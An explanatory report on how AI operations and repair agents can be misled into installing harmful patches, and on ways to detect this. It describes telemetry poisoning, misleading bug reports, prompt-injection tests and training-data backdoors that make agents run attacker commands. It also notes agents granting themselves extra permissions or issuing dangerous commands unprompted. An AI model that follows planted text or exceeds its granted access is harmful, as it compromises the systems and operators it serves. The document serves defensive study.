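# Detecting malicious patches in automated code and configuration changes

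## How automated changes are made and where they can be corrupted

Automated maintenance uses software to find and repair faults in other software. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents might help defenders, notes that most deployed self-healing systems only restart failed processes or shift load between machines. Agents built on large language models can also read logs and bug reports, write patches (changes to a program's code) and edit settings, and some organisations let them deploy the result with little human review. An adversary who corrupts any part of that process can make the defender's own system install a harmful change. Detecting malicious patches means noticing such a change before it goes live, or soon enough afterwards to undo it.

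Defenders have three main methods. Outlier analysis flags changes or behaviour that differ markedly from a baseline of normal behaviour. Invariant checking tests properties that must hold before and after every change, whatever its purpose. Independent re-validation checks a change again using evidence, tools or reviewers that its author did not supply or influence. How well each method works depends on which parts of the process the attacker can tamper with.

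### One change from start to finish

An imaginary online shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of every version of every file. The shop runs a storefront with a search box, a checkout, and a small service that calculates delivery costs. An operations agent looks after all of them. It is an AI system that diagnoses faults from telemetry and proposes or carries out fixes. Telemetry consists of the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself. A log line might record one failed payment, a metric the share of payments that failed in the past hour, and a trace the path of a single order from program to program.

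On a Saturday evening, the share of failed checkouts in the shop climbs. Logs show the checkout timing out after waiting two seconds for the delivery-cost service, and a customer files a bug report about the same fault. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls the work that follows failure perception (noticing that something is wrong), root cause analysis (finding out why) and assisted remediation (helping to fix it). The agent finds that the checkout requests a delivery cost once for every item in the basket, so large orders time out.

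The agent writes a patch that asks once per order. It also raises the time limit from two seconds to five. The limit is in a text file in the repository because the shop practises configuration as code, which means keeping settings, including server addresses and access rules, in versioned files that people and agents edit like program code. The agent saves both edits as a commit, a recorded set of changes to files with an author and a message. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version of the code. Some organisations give the patch-writing to a separate repair agent, an AI system that turns a bug report into a code patch, but the shop uses one agent for both jobs.

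The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests a change before the project accepts it. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* lists the typical checks: automated tests, a check on whether the new code affects existing features, a scan for security vulnerabilities, and a check that the change will combine with the rest of the project. An engineer reads the differences between the old and new files and approves them. After the merge, a build job, an automated task that runs on a machine called a runner, turns the source code into an installable package and deploys it to the shop's servers. Failed checkouts fall back to their usual level. The agent reads the new telemetry and closes the incident, and that telemetry becomes part of the evidence for the next change.

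Each of these steps runs under an account. A permission lets an account perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading the checkout logs. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns to accounts. In the shop, the agent's role lets it read telemetry, write draft code, open pull requests, and merge small configuration edits by itself once the tests pass. The agent has no login on the payment servers, but the build job does, because it installs software there. The build job also runs whatever instructions the merged files contain. The agent's effective permissions (everything an account can do directly or by acting through other accounts, jobs and credentials) therefore extend to the payment servers, even though no administrator explicitly granted it that access.

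### Where harm can enter

An attacker can corrupt a change before the agent writes anything. In telemetry poisoning, the attacker plants false or misleading content in telemetry so that whoever acts on it makes a bad change. If the storefront logs what customers type into the search box, a stranger can put text of their choosing in front of the agent. Log entries that blame the fraud check for slow checkouts might lead the agent to switch it off. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports tests in which researchers steered operations agents with planted telemetry. Every later step can then work as designed, with the agent reasoning soundly from a false premise and the tests passing because the edit is valid.

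A trojan patch, which does what it claims but also carries a hidden harmful function, enters one step later, with the proposal. A trojan version of Saturday's patch would fix the timeouts but also treat one particular discount code as proof of payment. Telemetry improves after such a patch, so the usual test of a repair, whether the errors stopped, is nearly worthless as a test of its safety. The same is true for some repairs made in good faith. Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that a fix that keeps a program running past an exploited vulnerability can be worse than a crash, for instance if it lets an attacker past an authorisation check.

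Reading the code more closely is only a limited help in detecting malicious changes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a day-long discussion among ten practitioners in software supply-chain security, who found it very hard to judge intent from a single commit because a harmful change can look like an honest mistake. They thought a reviewer might also need to know the contributor's past record and the change's downstream effects. A discussion among ten people under a rule of anonymity is weak evidence of how often problems occur, but it is fair evidence of what practitioners find difficult.

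Gradual privilege escalation has no single point of entry, because effective permissions grow through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose that in March the shop's agent gets permission to read build logs so that it can diagnose a failed build. In May it gets permission to restart builds, and in July to edit the file that defines the build job. Each grant solves a real problem, but after the third, the agent can have the build job run almost anything on the payment servers. An engineer who looks only at July's request sees a one-line edit.

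Common practices make automated changes easier to corrupt. Participants in the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe warned that overly permissive runners can undermine an otherwise well-secured pipeline. They also complained that it is often unclear which workload ran a build, and discussed giving each agent its own identity so that its actions are not recorded only under a shared account. Ciocarlie and colleagues observe that the default policies of operating-system access-control tools usually allow too much or are too complicated for operators to tailor, and that many operators switch them off or work around them.

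### Who can write to what

The same bad change can come from very different people, or originate entirely inside the organisation. Knowing what an attacker can write to is more useful than knowing who they are, because a detector can use evidence that the attacker cannot alter.

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send requests or file bugs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies attacks on AI security analysts through log content, defines this kind of attacker precisely. The attacker can send traffic to public services, but has no credentials or access to the internal network, and cannot alter log entries once the logging system has taken them in. The study assumes that the AI analyst only labels, summarises and recommends. The shop's agent edits files and merges some of its changes, so the same planted text could do more damage there, with fewer people between the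 text and its effects.

A malicious contributor has legitimate access to part of the code and may do useful work for a long time before attacking, as the person behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils did. Someone with a stolen account starts with the trust its owner had earned. The potential damage depends on the account, since a junior developer's login gives access to drafts, while the build job's credentials give direct access to the servers.

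The remaining two cases concern the agent, and people often confuse them. A corrupted model is one that somebody has tampered with, for example by poisoning its training data so that it later misbehaves in chosen situations. An agent can also cause harm without any adversary. For example, an agent told to clear a "permission denied" error can do so by granting itself a role with more permissions.

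| Source of the harm | Can write to | What the defender can still trust | Likeliest threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without an account | Text that the shop logs, such as search terms and delivery notes; public bug reports | The code, the accounts, the model, and stored log entries as a true copy of what arrived | False evidence |
| Malicious contributor | Draft code, tests, pull-request descriptions, review comments | Code from before the contributor arrived; other reviewers; the build job | Trojan patch, whole or in pieces |
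| Holder of a stolen account | Everything within that account's effective permissions | Accounts, records and backups outside those permissions | Any of the three |
| Corrupted model | The agent's diagnoses, patches, tests and explanations | Telemetry the agent cannot edit; tools and reviewers that do not rely on the same model | Trojan patch |
| The agent itself, with no adversary | Everything its account can edit, and whatever the build job does with those edits | Records the agent cannot edit; the administrators who assign roles | Accumulated permissions |

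The sources that the third column lists as trusted can become unreliable. Telemetry is good evidence against a malicious contributor only until the shop deploys a patch that changes what the checkout writes to its logs. A reviewer's judgment is good evidence against a corrupted model only if the reviewer doesn't use the same model to check the patch. Attackers can also move between rows. For example, an outsider who tricks an engineer into revealing a password becomes the holder of a stolen account.

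### How much of the work people still check

Much of the table relies on human reviewers, and the amount of work they face has grown quickly. On GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% of the total in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, about 110 million in that month alone, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the company's annual report. In September, 90% of pull requests with agent involvement merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. These counts mix serious systems with weekend experiments (new repositories have supplied about 55% of all commits since June), so they are a poor guide to what runs in a bank or a hospital. Within one large company, Google, AI generates three quarters of new code and human developers then review it, according to the company's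 own figure, reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

Elsewhere, whether anyone reviews the code varies a lot. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 by who had handled them. In 78.9% of cases, one developer read the agent's code, fixed what needed fixing and merged it (Help Net Security, *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026). The two findings may well describe the same habit, since a developer can read and merge a patch without leaving a formal review. Whether that developer leaves one makes little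 difference to security, because if their account is stolen, nobody else checks the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that human review is least common for accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in large numbers. In open-source repositories for AI research and development, a human other than the author reviewed less than 30% of those accounts' pull requests, compared with about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was also typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. An operations agent that works around the clock is much more like the high-volume accounts than like a developer with an AI assistant.

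Companies seem to keep human review for longer, which slows them down. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Human reviewers also sent changes back for correction almost twice as often, and AI systems wrote only 23% of review comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Reviewers in these firms are therefore still catching problems, but they have a longer queue to work through, which is a reason to automate the checking as well.

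The shop's agent edits its own pipeline, and agents' changes of this kind merge more often than their bug fixes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.48% merged. The rate was 79% for CI changes, 74% for build changes and 64% for bug fixes. Merge rates don't directly measure scrutiny, and many CI edits are short and routine. Still, the higher rates matter because these files control which tests run and what the build job may do.

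### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Any check that a defender adds to this pipeline will make two kinds of mistake, and it takes two numbers to describe them:

- Detection rate = malicious changes flagged ÷ all malicious changes.
- False-alarm rate = harmless changes flagged ÷ all harmless changes.

Suppose the shop tests a detector, and it flags 40 of 50 malicious patches and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector could catch every malicious patch by flagging every change, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

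*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports both detection and false-alarm rates for an AI system that responds to security incidents. A filter in front of the model is meant to catch instructions that attackers have planted in the data. On a collection of attacks put together for the paper, the filter raised the detection rate (recall) from 25.0% to 94.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Because the test used the paper's own collection, an attacker who studies the filter may do better against it. The system also restricts the model to a fixed list of intentions, which ordinary code expands into commands, so a planted instruction that gets past the filter still cannot make the model write its own command. The shop cannot adopt this protection in full, because its agent has to write new code.

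At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an organization that runs 10,000 harmless log entries a day through such a filter would see about ten false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many real attacks arrive among them. If attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when both error rates are low.

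## False telemetry and misleading bug reports

An outsider without an account can influence an automated repair through the telemetry an operations agent reads or the public bug reports a repair agent works from. Unlike training-data poisoning, neither route requires corrupting the model.

### How an outsider's words get into telemetry

Logs are useful because they accurately record what a system received, including text chosen by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating break-ins to cloud services, lists some of the fields that outsiders fill in: stored file names, request parameters, and the "user agent" string that identifies a browser. When a cloud provider records these fields accurately, it also passes the outsider's text to every program that reads the log. The paper argues that setting up decoys to trap intruders increases this exposure,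 because anyone who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read what they wrote.

The easiest way for an attacker to get text into telemetry is to cause errors. Engineers need to see which input caused a failure, so a well-designed application logs a failed request along with some of its contents. A failed login leaves the attempted user name in the log, and a request for a missing page leaves the requested address. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026, first released in August 2025) describes a tool that sends malformed requests to an application through its public pages. For every 100 requests, the tool left about 5 entries containing its text in the telemetry of a demonstration online shop, 22 in a hotel-booking system and 75 in a social network. Enforcing a strict log format does not stop this attack, because it does not depend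 on breaking the format.

### How a false explanation leads to a harmful fix

Suppose an attacker wants the imaginary shop to go back to an old version of its web server software because that version has a known security hole. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, and writes in them that the current version is causing the failures and that the shop should install the older one. The failures are real, and there are enough of them to set off an alert. When the shop's agent investigates, it finds hundreds of errors, along with a plausible explanation and an easy remedy. If the agent installs the older version, the attacker can break in through the hole.

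Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal without doing what its designers wanted. Here, the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agents in their tests often made the false story more convincing by adding details they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer reviewing such a proposal therefore sees accurate technical details alongside a false cause.

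In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data so that a model follows them instead of its assigned task. A false explanation leaves the task unchanged, and the agent keeps trying to repair the system. To compare the two, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt-injection phrasings, keeping the delivery method and the harmful remedy the same. They tested these on the combination of agent, model and application that had been easiest to attack, and none of the attempts succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%.

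*Poisoning the Watchtower* found a similar pattern when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as a security analyst. Direct orders to disregard earlier instructions never got the model to label a malicious log entry harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of entries when the system had no defences. Text that imitated the log's structure spoiled 96% of the model's summaries, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down without explicitly calling it harmless. A monitor that checked only for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures. The strongest of the simple defences tested lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average includes two kinds of attack that almost never worked. Even with this defence, text that imitated the log's structure spoiled 38% of summaries.

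A command can also succeed if it looks like part of normal operations. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave AI debugging agents tools to carry them out. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials of one test, but in all five trials of another it ran a command that the log presented as a documented repair procedure. The text's plausibility to someone looking for a fix seems to matter most, whether or not it is phrased as an order.

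### The AIOpsDoom tests

Pasquini and colleagues call their attack tool AIOpsDoom. They assume that the attacker can use only the target's public interface and does not know which agent or model the target runs or which inputs it logs. They also assume that the defender is unaware of this kind of attack. They tested two agents from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud systems and their faults. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, and Flash also supervises the workflow and takes account of past failures. They ran each agent on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in all three demonstration applications.

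The attacker tried to make the agent produce one of three fixes: adding a malicious source of software packages, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The agent produced the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials, which covered every combination five times. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network and 82% on the hotel system, where the attacker's text could reach the agent only as part of a web address and was garbled by the encoding. It succeeded in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 96% with the older GPT-4o. Even without an alert, when Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the systems on a schedule, it adopted the attacker's fix in 11 of 15 runs.

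A trial counted as a success when the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, so a human reviewer could still have refused some of these fixes. An AI model judged whether they matched, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes. The applications also had no genuine fault, which is a bigger limitation. The false explanation had to account only for errors the attack had caused, whereas an agent investigating a real outage would also find evidence of the true cause. However, an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

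Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Shah's April 2026 tests included newer models but did not repeat AIOpsDoom. Shah put 32 attack texts, most of which contained a specific command, directly into the logs and tested eight models five times on each text. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. When the prompt allowed the agents to fix problems, the share of trials in which a model tried to run the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agents were told to report their findings without carrying out fixes, the rate was 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model.

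An agent that refuses to copy a planted command may still issue other dangerous ones. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 71.9% of trials, but in 19.4% it issued other commands that the test classed as dangerous. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the attack texts influenced its choices. Opus 4.6 issued such commands in 15.6% of the attack trials, but also in 18% of the harmless ones, which suggests that an agent too quick to act on what it reads can do damage without an attacker.

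### Why general filters miss these attacks

Pasquini and colleagues tested three prompt-injection filters on the AIOpsDoom texts. These filters are separate programs that scan text before the agent reads it, and many organisations would use one to try to solve this problem. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the texts. DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt to it, detected 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

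The filters did no better in Shah's tests. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. According to Shah, developers train these filters on blatant attempts to override a model, while timestamps, service names and error messages make an attack look like routine operational text. The incident-response filter in the previous section did far better, but it was tested against planted instructions, and false explanations may contain no instruction to detect.

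Checking the proposed action avoids some of this difficulty, because the checker does not have to recognise that a log entry or bug report is false. Shah recommends letting agents read freely, requiring human approval for any change to infrastructure, and blocking changes to permissions altogether. A new source of software packages deserves scrutiny however convincing the log entry that prompted its use. Waiting for approval before every change slows an operations agent down, and it loses much of its advantage at night.

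### AIOpsShield: removing the outsider's text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, makes no attempt to decide whether a piece of text is malicious. It removes all the text that outsiders could have written. This is feasible because most telemetry has a fixed structure. A failed login always produces the same sentence, for example, with a different time and user name each time. The defender prepares the system before the agent goes into service:

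1. A crawler lists every page and function of the application that accepts input. Engineers can add any that it misses.
2. The attack tool, now in the defender's hands, sends requests to each of these with a harmless, unique marker in place of the attacker's text.
3. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. Wherever it appears, an outsider could have put text there.
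4. For each kind of entry found, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. Software tests the pattern on several random strings and sends it back for correction if it fails. For entries already in a strict data format, ordinary code derives the pattern.
5. AIOpsShield labels the parts that contained the marker as untrusted.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry before it reaches the agent, matches each entry against the patterns, and replaces every untrusted part with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one customer caused fifty failures without being able to read what that customer typed. The original entries stay in storage for human engineers.

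The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the method works as designed, but the attacks came from the same tool that had mapped the entry points. An attacker who finds an input that the crawler missed can still get text through. Defenders have an advantage in finding such inputs because they can read the source code, which attackers usually cannot. Pasquini and colleagues also recommend checking the patterns by hand, and acknowledge that some logs may be too irregular for any pattern to capture.

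The patterns also go out of date in an automated repair system. AIOpsShield assumes that the defender knows every form of log entry in advance, but an agent's patch can add a new error message that quotes customer input. The defender would have to repeat the preparation after each patch that changes what the application logs.

Removing text can also remove evidence. To measure this loss, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tasks came from only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If the shop's delivery-cost service crashed whenever a delivery note contained a particular symbol, the agent would see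 that certain notes cause crashes but not the symbol they share. Agents that investigate break-ins would lose even more, since the text of a hostile request is often the main evidence of what the attacker was trying to do.

AIOpsShield also leaves false numbers unchanged. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker gets the agent to recommend a malicious library without any persuasive text, by reporting successes for that library and failures for a secure one. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether a single customer or access key accounts for most of the bad results. An attacker who shifts the averages gradually is harder to detect.

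### Keeping untrusted text apart and signing records

In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) propose replacing conventional logs with records designed for agents. An application would report facts in fixed fields, for instance that the payment service had gone from "ready" to "degraded" and that one of its three copies was still running. Each record would describe a change of state, a measurement, a relationship between components, or a snapshot of the current state. Free text, such as an error message that quotes a customer, would go into separate storage. The main record would hold only a reference to the text and a cryptographic digest, a short code that no longer matches the text if anyone alters it.

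The application signs each batch of records and includes a digest of the previous batch, which links the batches. A collector checks the signature and the link before it accepts a batch. It also regularly sends a signed note of the latest batch to a separate location, so an attacker who controls the storage cannot delete the most recent records unnoticed. Before an agent reads the records it requested, another check reports whether they are complete, cut short, altered or missing a section. The agent can then distinguish an hour with no errors from an hour with no records, which is often impossible with ordinary logs.

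In tests reported by He and Yu, the system detected all 500 attempts to tamper with stored records, and none of the 50 prompt-injection attempts against each tested version succeeded. With only 50 attempts per version, the true success rate could still be several percent. The design also depends on trusting the software that produces the records and the collector that accepts them. The signatures give no protection if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the application, or if the application never reports an event.

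A signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed record can still contain a false claim from a stranger's request. The protection against telemetry poisoning comes from storing free text separately, and the agent loses some of it whenever it reads that text to diagnose a difficult fault. AIOpsShield is also easier to adopt because it sits in front of existing logs, whereas He and Yu's system requires developers to change how their applications report events.

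### Bug reports that ask for harmful changes

Neither defence helps much with bug reports, which are free text. If a repair agent replaced a customer's description of a fault with a label, it could not repair the fault.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, generated 51 misleading bug reports about five well-known Python projects. Using private copies of the projects, they gave the reports to SWE-agent, an open-source repair agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. SWE-agent wrote a patch for every report, and two security experts judged that 46 of the patches did what the attacker intended. Of the 38 reports meant to create a security problem, 33 succeeded. The other 13 successful patches only wasted reviewers' time or computing resources.

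Of those 38 reports, 14 were requests to remove an earlier security fix on the grounds that it had broken legitimate uses of the software, and 13 of the resulting patches brought the old vulnerability back. Another 14 were requests for insecure code under some plausible pretext, and 10 of them worked. The remaining 10 all worked. They targeted the project's automated tests, where code in a patch can leak passwords and keys before anyone merges the patch.

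Przymus and colleagues then tried several ways of detecting the attacks. The best filter on incoming reports was OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted to check for anything suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 malicious reports (47%) and 3 of 100 ordinary reports from one of the projects. Requiring a fixed answer format reduced false alarms to one but also cut detections to 18. Ready-made filters did much worse. Meta's LlamaGuard models flagged nothing, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five reports.

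The projects' own tests clearly failed for 12 of the 51 finished patches, and 35 patches caused no new failures. CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, flagged none. GitHub's Copilot review feature made security-related comments on 30 patches, but only one of those comments was in the category that Copilot presents with high confidence. A person had to read the others and recognise what they meant. The researchers did not measure how often Copilot makes similar comments on harmless patches, so its detection rate was 58% but its false-alarm rate is unknown. Combining Copilot with the best filter caught 35 of the 51 attacks.

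Human reviewers would probably do better if they had the time. Przymus and colleagues found the reports plausible at first glance, but thought a careful reader would stop most of them. Reports that asked to remove a security fix were among the harder ones to recognise. Attackers also spend less than defenders. Writing a misleading report cost about $0.0003, while checking one with o4-mini cost about $0.003 and producing a patch cost $0.87 on average.

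### SWEADV: a real bug with an extra request

Many of those reports described problems that did not exist or were not faults, so trying to reproduce them on a clean copy might have exposed some. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that weakness by building their benchmark, SWEADV, from 150 genuine bugs in Python projects. For each bug, a language model wrote five versions of the report, making 750 in total. Each version kept the real problem but added a request for supporting code that would let an attacker run commands, load unsafe data, write files where they should not go, exhaust the system's resources, or weaken the protection of sensitive values.

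The researchers gave the altered bug reports to a repair agent called mini_swe, running on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R in turn. An attack counted as successful only if the patch passed the project's tests and contained the harmful code, connected so that it would run. On average, 51.7% of the attacks succeeded. The agents inserted working harmful code in more than three quarters of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the tests, which were unrelated to security. The agents fixed the real bugs about as often as they did with the original reports, so the quality of the repair did not reveal the attack.

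When constructing the attacks, the researchers kept a report only if it had already led another model to write the harmful code in a trial repair. The 51.7% figure therefore applies to attacks tested in advance, which a serious attacker could also do. The researchers also tried the 206 attacks that had fooled all three of the other models on Claude Opus 4.5, and 85.4% succeeded. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The result shows that a stronger model can be fooled by the same reports, but not that stronger models are more vulnerable, because every attack in the sample had already worked on all the other models.

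Trad and colleagues report their detectors' performance mainly as accuracy, the share of all items, malicious and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly. Before repair, a language model that judged the bug reports was 62.3% accurate when its prompt described what to look for, and 44.5% accurate without that guidance. After repair, static analysis, which inspects code for known dangerous patterns without running it, was 39.4% accurate. Language models that were given the static-analysis findings when judging the patch averaged 55.4%.

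These accuracies are hard to compare with those from other studies because roughly four fifths of the test items were malicious. A check that flagged everything would have been about 80% accurate. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct. These scores and the proportions of malicious and harmless items imply the approximate rates in the last two columns below.

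| Check | Material examined | Accuracy | Implied detection rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge, before repair | Bug report | 62.3% | 55% | 2% |
| Static analysis, after repair | Patch | 39.4% | 24% | Close to 0% |
| Model as judge, after repair | Patch and static-analysis findings | 55.4% | 45% | 5% |
| Model as judge, after repair | Bug report, patch and static-analysis findings | 65.9% | 58% | 3% |

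Trad and colleagues describe the 55.4% as slightly better than a coin toss. The implied rates are more informative, since they show that the judges seldom objected to harmless patches but missed more than half of the malicious ones. If one bug report in a thousand were malicious, the check before repair would still raise about 36 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Why these patches look ordinary

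Trad and colleagues investigated why the judges failed by having GPT-5.4 sort the judges' stated reasons in 600 malicious cases that had passed the combined check in the last row of the table. A manual check of a sample matched its sorting 95.4% of the time. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the harmful code as part of an ordinary repair or new feature. In one of them, the report was a request for an option to skip certain checks, and the patch also wrote fingerprints of the system's secret values to a file. The judge found the option reasonable and overlooked that the extra code was unrelated to the request.

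In another 161 cases, the judge checked for an explicit statement of malicious intent and found none. In 19, it detected dangerous behaviour but attributed it to poor engineering, an ambiguity that the supply-chain practitioners in the previous section also described.

The kind of harm also affected what each check could find. Static analysis did best when the patch ran a command or loaded unsafe data, because both usually require calls to functions that its rules already list. It did worse on code that exhausts resources, which contains no obviously forbidden operation. Before repair, the judges were also worst at recognising requests for such code, because the reports presented it as extra input validation, which careful developers routinely add.

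Trad and colleagues conclude that the judges often recognised a legitimate purpose in the report but failed to check whether the security-sensitive code served it. Giving a judge both the report and the patch lets it compare them, which may be why the combined check did best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the combined check's accuracy rose to 75.8%, which implies a detection rate of about 70%. The check can still fail because the attacker writes the report and can include a believable reason for the harmful code, so that the patch matches the request.

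## Poisoned training data and poisoned benchmarks

Telemetry poisoning and misleading bug reports feed false input to an uncorrupted model. An attacker can also corrupt the repair agent itself, so that it writes bad patches even when the telemetry and bug reports are accurate.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers pre-train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text and code, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as bug reports paired with good patches. An attacker can publish poisoned documents where a pre-training crawl will collect them, or slip poisoned examples into the fine-tuning set. Someone with access to the finished model file, called a checkpoint, can tamper with the weights without changing the original data.

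Some experimental agents rewrite their own instructions and tools to score better on a benchmark, a set of test tasks. An attacker who supplies the benchmark can influence those rewrites, also without changing the model's weights.

### Poisoned documents and examples

Roei Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that poisoned training data could make code completion models, which suggest the next piece of code as a developer types, recommend insecure settings such as a weak encryption mode. The researchers could also aim the attack at the files of one project or one developer.

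Later studies of pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. At every size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

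The researchers implanted a backdoor that made the model produce random text, not insecure code, when a trigger phrase appeared. They could measure this effect without further training, but did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In separate fine-tuning tests, the team also implanted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

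In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the work of an operations agent. They pre-trained three small models on web text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger, an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The agent with 4 billion parameters issued that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

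This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. A share of 0.1% was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger instead of a file path, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time in a single run at 0.1%, and 1.4% of the time in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how much poison a harmful action requires, at least in models this small. The planted command was always the same, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent write hidden flaws adapted to each program it edits.

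### Finding poisoned examples with spectral signatures

A defender who holds the training data can search it for poison. One method, spectral signatures, comes from work on image classifiers that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018. A model that responds to a trigger has to represent it internally, so poisoned examples often have something in common inside the model that clean examples lack. The method looks for that common feature in five steps:

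1. Run each of the *n* training examples through the trained model and record the activity of one internal layer as a vector, a list of numbers. Call the vector for example *i* r<sub>i</sub>.
2. Calculate the mean of all the vectors, μ, and subtract it from each one: c<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − μ.
3. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the vector v of length 1 that makes the sum of (c<sub>i</sub> · v)² as large as possible.
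4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: s<sub>i</sub> = (c<sub>i</sub> · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually somewhat more than the number of poisoned ones expected, and train the model again.

The method works only if the poison accounts for the greatest variance. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share *p* of the data, their average lies a distance *D* from the average of the clean examples, and each group has variance *w* along the line between the two averages. The total variance along that line is then *w* + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*².

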